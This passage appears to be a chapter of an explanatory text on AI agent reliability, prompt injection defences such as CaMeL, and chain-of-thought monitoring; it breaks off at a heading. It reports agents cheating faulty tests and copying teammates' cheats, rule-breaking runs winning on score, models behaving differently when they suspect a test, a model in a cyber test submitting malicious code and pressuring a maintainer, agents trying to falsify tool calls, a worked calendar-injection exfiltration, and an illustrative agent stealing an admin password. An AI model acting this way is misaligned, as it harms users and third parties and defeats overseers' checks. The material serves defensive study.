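If an agent's plan is an unreliable guide to what it will do, people can look at its past runs instead. A record of many runs gives a good estimate of how often the agent succeeds. It is less useful for predicting any particular run, and it can be misleading about situations the earlier runs did not include.

### Why identical runs differ

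Some of the variation comes from random sampling. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. This happens because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely.

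Observations vary too. A website may have changed since the last run, or a test may time out because the computer is busy.

The loop then magnifies these differences, because the model reads the results of each step before choosing the next. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's checkout looked at the payment settings before the log. It might change them, see no improvement and spend the rest of the run investigating the payment company. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, finds that results vary most on complex tasks involving several applications, where runs can diverge at more points.

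Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Runs on the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Across ten runs of the benchmark with identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. A two-point improvement measured from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

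### Succeeding more than once

If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent run, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability p^k. At 90% reliability, it succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so it gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over many tasks. The table shows two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column follows from the two before it.

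| Agent | Average success rate (%) | Solved at least once in five attempts (%) | Solved five times out of five (%) | Mixed results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 | 27.1 |

DeepSWE-preview repaired 15.5% of the faults in all five attempts. If every fault had been equally hard, its average success rate of 34.4% would have produced only 0.5% (0.344^5). The difference arises because it nearly always repairs some faults and never repairs others. Past runs on the same task therefore predict its success much better than a benchmark average does. For over a third of the faults, though, some of the five attempts succeeded and others failed.

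### Succeeding at every step

As with the steps of an advance plan, the chance that all *n* steps of a run succeed is p^n, where *p* is now the reliability of each step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which an agent's success rate falls to *s*:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | 10 steps all succeed | 100 steps | 500 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
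|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 6,932 steps |

An agent that makes errors one-tenth as often can work about ten times as long. A small improvement on short tasks can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

The formula assumes that one error ruins the run, but agents often notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. It would then complete a 100-step run 90% of the time instead of 37%. Repairs help less when an action is irreversible.

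The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If 100-step runs average one error each, but half have two errors and the other half have none, then half the runs succeed, more than the 37% the formula predicts.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also make further errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time, but it did so less than half the time.

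To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This was also true of larger models.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. But the models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may have protected them. An agent that carries its reasoning forward, as interleaved reasoning requires, might be more affected by its old mistakes.

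In a separate test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced both, and real tasks are much less uniform than adding numbers, so these figures do not show how long an agent can work on a website or a program.

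### What repeated runs show

To see whether agents are becoming more dependable, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each task five times, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. One measure, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

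(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes out of five give only 0.36.

Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability also includes how well agents handle faults and reworded instructions, and how well they judge their own success. It improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. A reviewer could therefore more easily predict which kinds of action an agent would take, such as searching the web or running code, than when it would take them.

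Newer models did improve in two ways that matter for safety. They broke the customer-service rules less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on the general research tasks, they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is accurate on average, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check.

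Rare misconduct is especially easy to miss in a few runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same combination than average scores varied between combinations. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations could score higher 28% to 44% of the time.

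In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke rules about how to use the data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no violations 85% of the time. But someone who ran the agent many times and kept the highest-scoring program would probably choose one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting such programs before comparing scores.

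### Are failures erratic or systematic?

An agent that fails unpredictably needs different safeguards from one that consistently pursues the wrong aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They had models attempt the same questions, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores 1.

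Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on tasks including science questions and software repair. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more erratic. However, telling models to reason for longer made most of them slightly more consistent. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of its inconsistency.

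Larger Qwen3 models made less erratic errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as erratic or more so. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model's behaviour becomes less erratic overall. For example, if bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 6 to 4, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

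Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate where the objective is wrong. The Hugging Face attack, which focused on the scorer, is an example. Some failures are consistent even on ordinary tasks. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.10 out of 1 on all three attempts at an expense claim.

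Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can rarely do the same with actions in a system it cannot reset.

### When observations change an agent's conduct

Even a long record of an agent's behavior can be a poor guide to its next run if the agent sees something new. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when an agent sees a teammate cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

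Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All of these agents used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had the same rule in their instructions.

Agents may have taken the cheat they saw as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team with an empty record when they were not told this. But agents could also learn how to cheat from the record. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one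 still cheated.

The effect sometimes carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

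Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming, so it is unknown how often agents copy each other's cheats in ordinary use. However, one agent in the Hugging Face attack also cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

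None of this is erratic in Hägele and colleagues' sense. An observer could have predicted the cheating well from what was in the record. Someone who knew only how the agents behaved when alone would have expected a cheating rate of 7%, when the actual rate was 94%.

### Why tests may not predict deployment

An agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

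That figure alone does not show that the model can tell tests from real work, since it might have the same suspicion during real work. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that models do distinguish the two to some extent. A simple classifier using the internal activity of six models could rank a test prompt above a real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

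The figure also does not show how the model's behaviour changed. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test, compared with 39% of those where it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some tasks that look more like tests may also be easier to refuse.

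In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which it deliberately gave the agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

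*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that nobody was real cannot fully explain its behaviour.

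Developers have published little about the size of these effects. The forum user cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse.

Tests can also fail to predict performance in deployment because conditions change. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried their agents' flight-delay programs on data from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained.

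### What stays predictable

The effect of a software-enforced limit can be much easier to predict than an agent's choices. In the flight-delay experiment, the harness limited each run to 18,000 seconds of computing time, and only two runs exceeded the limit, by at most 17 seconds. No agent saw the hidden scoring data, because none had access to it. Agents did break the rules about how to use the data, which existed only in the instructions.

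Such a limit still depends on the software that enforces it, and if it permits many actions, it does little to predict which ones an agent will take. In AISI's test, contacting strangers was not part of the agents' task, but they were technically able to do it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

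The owner of the online shop could likewise have the harness reject any connection limit above 60. The owner would still not know which limit the agent would choose, but could be confident that it would not be the 90 that made stock updates fail.

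## Can text from outside take over an agent's plan?

In Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's cheat get accepted was enough to change an agent's behavior. An outsider can also influence an agent deliberately by putting instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. This is called prompt injection, and when it succeeds, the agent follows the instructions as if they came from its user.

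### How an injection works

The model reads each observation in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request and its own reasoning. The harness can mark where an email starts and ends, but the model may still follow instructions inside it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the result as an agent obeying data it meant only to read.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of an assistant that can read a user's calendar and send email. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation, and its description includes a request to send the schedule to a second address. An agent that works step by step could then go wrong as follows:

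1. The model reasons that it needs the schedule and calls the calendar tool.
2. The harness returns the day's events, including the stranger's description.
3. The model takes the description as part of its task and writes that the schedule has two recipients.
4. It emails the schedule to the boss and to the stranger.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model, the harness or the user's account, and doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

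### Control flow and data flow

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines an agent's control flow as the selection and order of its actions. The agent's data flow is the route information takes through those actions, for instance from the calendar into the body of an email. The stranger's invitation changed the control flow by adding an email the user had not asked for.

Now suppose the assistant writes its whole plan before it opens the calendar. The plan has two calls: read today's events, then send an email to the boss with the body left blank. The harness fills in the blank later and runs no other calls. The table compares what the stranger's text could do in each case.

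| Possible effect of the hidden text | Agent replans after each observation | Steps fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email to the stranger | Yes | No |
| Open other messages and use what they contain | Yes | No |
| Change what the boss reads | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows a data-flow attack. If a model turns the calendar entries into a readable email, hidden text could make it give the wrong meeting time or write something else entirely.

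### Plan-then-execute as a defence

Plan-then-execute can use less text and prevent loops. It also improves security because the agent settles its control flow before it reads anything untrusted, as Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) explain in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. They call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. A ReAct agent lacks this protection because each observation can shape its next thought.

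The protection depends on the harness enforcing the plan. If the plan is only text in the model's context, like the unenforced plans that Oota and colleagues tested, the model could still add a step.

Even when an agent must follow its plan, text from outside can influence the details the plan leaves open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Text hidden in a file could still lead it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive, because the plan didn't specify which files to move or where.

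Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step. An agent adding up costs with a calculator then cannot send an email until the plan reaches the step for sending email. Replanning after a failure can undo this protection, because the planner may read an attacker's text in the result of the failed step.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that hidden text will sometimes fool the model. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build agents that meet this requirement.

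| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of preset actions and never sees the results. | Nothing through tool results | Responding to results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data. | Change the contents of a planned call | Choosing steps in light of results |
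| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no. | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. | Corrupt what the quarantined model returns | Planning around details in the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models. | Corrupt values that the program passes on | Steps the program doesn't provide for |
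| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its reply. | Affect the first tool call, if the text is in the request | Referring back to the request |

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request, which the user may have pasted from a website without noticing. Fixing the plan early doesn't help against such text, because the planner reads the request before making the plan.

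Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a malicious file that the model counts as an invoice, but could achieve the same result with a fake invoice.

In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model can use information without seeing it. For example, the quarantined model might find an email address in a message, and the harness stores the address under a name such as VAR. When the privileged model asks the harness to send a document to VAR, the harness replaces the name with the address.

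### CaMeL

If an attacker can change the address stored in VAR, the document goes to the wrong person even though every step was in the plan. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with a way to catch such data-flow attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language.
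2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
5. At each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are Python functions that decide whether the call may go ahead with those values.

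Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the address that Dana, a colleague, gave in her last message. A simplified program would be:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message = latest_message("Dana")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", message)
send_email(address, schedule)
```

An attacker who had got into Dana's account could put a different address in the message. The dual-model pattern alone would let the email go, because the attacker has changed a value and left the steps alone. With CaMeL, a policy could allow the call only if

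address ∈ R(schedule)

where R(schedule) is the set of people allowed to read the schedule. The attacker is not in that set, so the interpreter refuses. It would also refuse a new address that really was Dana's until someone added it, so the policies need care to be both safe and convenient.

Tags also have to survive when the program combines values. Under the usual rule in information-flow control, the security method behind these tags, a value *z* made from *x* and *y* gets

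S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Here S is the set of sources. If a summary draws on a public web page and a private email, both are sources, so only people who may read both can receive the summary, even if it rewords the email.

#### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that dual-model systems protect the control flow only if the quarantined model controls no part of it. The agent can then make only the calls that the planner chose without seeing the environment. A program with the rule "if the message is a complaint, issue a refund" does not fully meet this condition, because the message affects whether the agent issues a refund. The sender might get an undeserved refund, but could not make the agent take an action that isn't in the program.

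The tags can also miss some information. For example, a program might set a variable to 0 and change it to 1 only if a secret is true. If the variable stays 0, that reveals the secret is false, but *The LLMbda Calculus* shows that CaMeL does not tag a variable in a branch it never runs. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run, but a program that repeated the pattern could leak more.

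According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against tool-using agents. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes FIDES as tracking how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is.

#### Successors in 2026

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents. An agent that has read hostile text may pass it on when delegating work to another agent, which might then treat the text as a trusted request. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against the new system on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the system's average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents that each had their own safeguards.

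CaMeL checks its policies when the program reaches a tool call, so the interpreter may detect a problem only after earlier steps have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the agent never sends an email after opening a confidential file." This restores much of the safety appeal of separate planning, because software can examine the whole plan before anything happens.

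### What the separation costs

Fixing an agent's plan before it reads outside text limits the agent more when its next step depends heavily on what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. The plan only has to be flexible enough for requests such as telling all regular collaborators about a holiday, when the planner doesn't yet know how many there are.

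An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a planner that never sees the results of its query can't tell whether they answer the question or whether it should try another query. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because the right place to click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a variant that writes one line of the plan per turn and stores each result in a variable. The planner can then extend the plan during the task, but it still can't read the stored values.

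The online shop's checkout repair would be particularly difficult. The log might contain text typed by customers, so a strict design wouldn't let the planner read it. A quarantined model could read the log and choose a cause from a list, and the program would have a separate branch for each cause. But the agent in that example didn't suspect the connection limit until it had read the log. If the limit wasn't on the list, the program would have no branch for fixing it.

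Some systems accept a weaker guarantee to keep such tasks possible. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one in which a second model writes limits on tool use based on the user's request. Another lets the agent read untrusted data but blocks particular dangerous uses of it. Under rules like these, an agent could read the shop's log and replan, but could not send customers' details to an outside address. Hidden text could still mislead the agent about the cause of the fault.

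### Could training be enough?

If models learned to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, agents could keep reading and replanning freely without giving up any tasks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes one method, StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel.

Recent models give this view some support. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

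The security firm Gray Swan tests models with attacks collected in public competitions. In September 2026, its attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among the models from other developers in Anthropic's comparison, the lowest success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. For an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reported attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt and 33.6% with ten.

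#### Small risks and many targets

If an attack has probability *q* of working on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If an email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking any one agent, sending it to a thousand agents has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. Anthropic similarly wrote of its browser agent, when Opus 4.5 was current, that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

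#### Attackers who adapt

The Gray Swan figures also come from a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the company also uses an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. The table shows how a stronger version of Shade did against models with reasoning switched on, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

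| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 | 34.09% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 | 15.76% | 35 |

This test favours the attacker, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. But the score also depends heavily on the attacker used. With the older version of Shade, only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded.

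Fable 5.1 may resist attacks better than the table suggests. Anthropic's software passes requests that look like possible cyberattacks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and it did this with about 64% of requests in the test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is the best evidence here that training helps, but the software may have passed on the most dangerous requests and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones, and it makes little difference to a user which model an attacker fooled.

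#### Uneven progress

Resistance can also fall from one version to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although added safeguards closed the gap. Resistance can vary widely between settings too. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding test, but that when the model worked through a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

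Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Outside testers keep finding weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four research teams that broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July. PromptArmor, an AI security company, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

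#### Combining the defences

Anthropic had its best results when it added safeguards to the model's own defenses. In a test with 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. The safeguards combined the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past one check on what the agent read and another on what it did. Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how well the safeguards would withstand someone trying to defeat them.

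Training and separation can also work together. Even in CaMeL, hidden text can cause the quarantined model to return a false value, and training can make that less likely. For an email assistant whose steps rarely depend on what it reads, a program fixed in advance guarantees that outside text can't change the plan, with little loss of usefulness. An agent that has to read a log to find a fault needs more freedom, so it depends more on the model's resistance to hidden instructions and on limits to what a hijacked agent could do.

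## What does reading an agent's reasoning reveal that its actions do not?

An agent that falls for a prompt injection sometimes writes down why it is obeying. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Someone who saw only the tool call would see a payment that might look like one the user had asked for.

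### Three kinds of monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often another language model (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The table shows what a monitor could have seen in the Hugging Face attack, depending on what it read.

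| What the monitor reads | What it could see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Agents using Hugging Face credentials and running code on its servers | That some agents knew they had no permission |
| Reasoning only | Agents' interest in the scorer and their plans for getting access to it | What a command really did, if the agent described it wrongly |
| Both | Each command beside the stated reason for it and the result | Anything the model neither wrote down nor did with a tool |

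Reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. If an agent enters the wrong server because it misread an address, clearer instructions may solve the problem. Another agent wrote that its user had not authorised the attack and then carried on, so clearer instructions would not have helped. Reasoning can also show options that an agent rejects. One agent noticed that it could delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to, a decision that would not appear in a list of its actions.

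An agent's actions are better evidence of what happened than its reasoning, because the harness can record a command whether or not the model describes it accurately. The record needs to come from the harness because many of the agents in that attack looked for ways to falsify their own tool calls.

Showing a monitor an agent's reasoning does not always help, because an innocent explanation could lead the monitor to accept an action that would have looked suspicious by itself. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

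### Seeing an intention before the action

A monitor can read the model's reasoning and its tool call before the call runs, provided the harness waits for the monitor. Logs are available only after the model has acted, as Tatsat and Shater (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of agents' decisions to use tools.

A harness can also hold a tool call for a monitor that reads only actions. Reasoning gives the most extra warning when the harm takes several steps. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's checkout has no permission to change the database, and its run goes like this:

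| Step | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The backup settings may contain the administrator's password. With that, I could change the limit myself. | Read the backup settings. |
| 2 | The password is here. Log in with it. | Log in as the administrator. |
| 3 | Raise the limit. | Change the database. |

Reading a settings file is a normal part of finding a fault, so a monitor that sees only actions has little reason to flag the agent until step 2. A monitor that also reads the reasoning can stop the agent at step 1, before it has the password. If the monitor reviews a log every hour, all three steps may be finished before it checks any of them.

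The reasoning gives extra warning only if the model writes down its intention early. If the model first mentions the password in the same response as the login, the reasoning gives no earlier warning than the tool call, although it still explains the login.

### Why models write their intentions down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to contain useful evidence. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, and it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to.

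Models need to write out long reasoning because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers. Results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long chain of steps in which each depends on the last must therefore pass through the text at some point. The text serves as the model's working memory, like the partial results a person writes down when multiplying two large numbers on paper.

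Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn language from human writing. They think many of the most severe harms, such as secretly sabotaging a project, would take enough planning that a model would have to write some of it down.

Reasoning models write down their intentions partly because of how developers train them. If training rewards only the final result, nothing directly discourages a model from writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning, even when training penalises the same content in its answers. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases like "Let's hack". This tendency is less dependable than a need to reason in writing, because a model could lose it or learn to suppress it while remaining just as capable.

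Korbak and colleagues caution that a model may write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the harmful part internally, and that some dangerous actions need little thought. Deleting a database, for example, can take a single command. A stated intention to misbehave is therefore good evidence of a problem, but harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. Their argument describes models in 2025, and UK AISI now reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

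### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of three types in 24 environments, some of which involve tools. Each evaluation measures how well a monitor can predict a particular fact about an agent's behaviour.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint | Whether the change is why the agent behaved differently |
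| Process | Set a problem with few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the agent took |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the result has that property |

The score is called g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor's score is its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches, multiplied by its true negative rate, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

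A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the monitor that scores 0.72 reviews 1,000 runs, of which 10 involve cheating. It catches 9 of them but also flags 198 of the 990 honest runs, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor may still be useful if the response to an alarm takes few resources, such as having the model try again.

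#### What the monitors could tell

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. Larger and more capable models generally made better monitors. Letting a monitor reason for longer also helped, and OpenAI found that, with o4-mini as the agent, it helped more when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning.

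Agents that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can be about as capable as a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the drawbacks of choosing the smaller model, which include more computation and can include a small loss of capability.

Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", also made it easier to monitor. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer and not the reasoning behind it, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

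Results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether models change their behaviour to please a user. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that each covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning.

#### Mistaking chance for an effect

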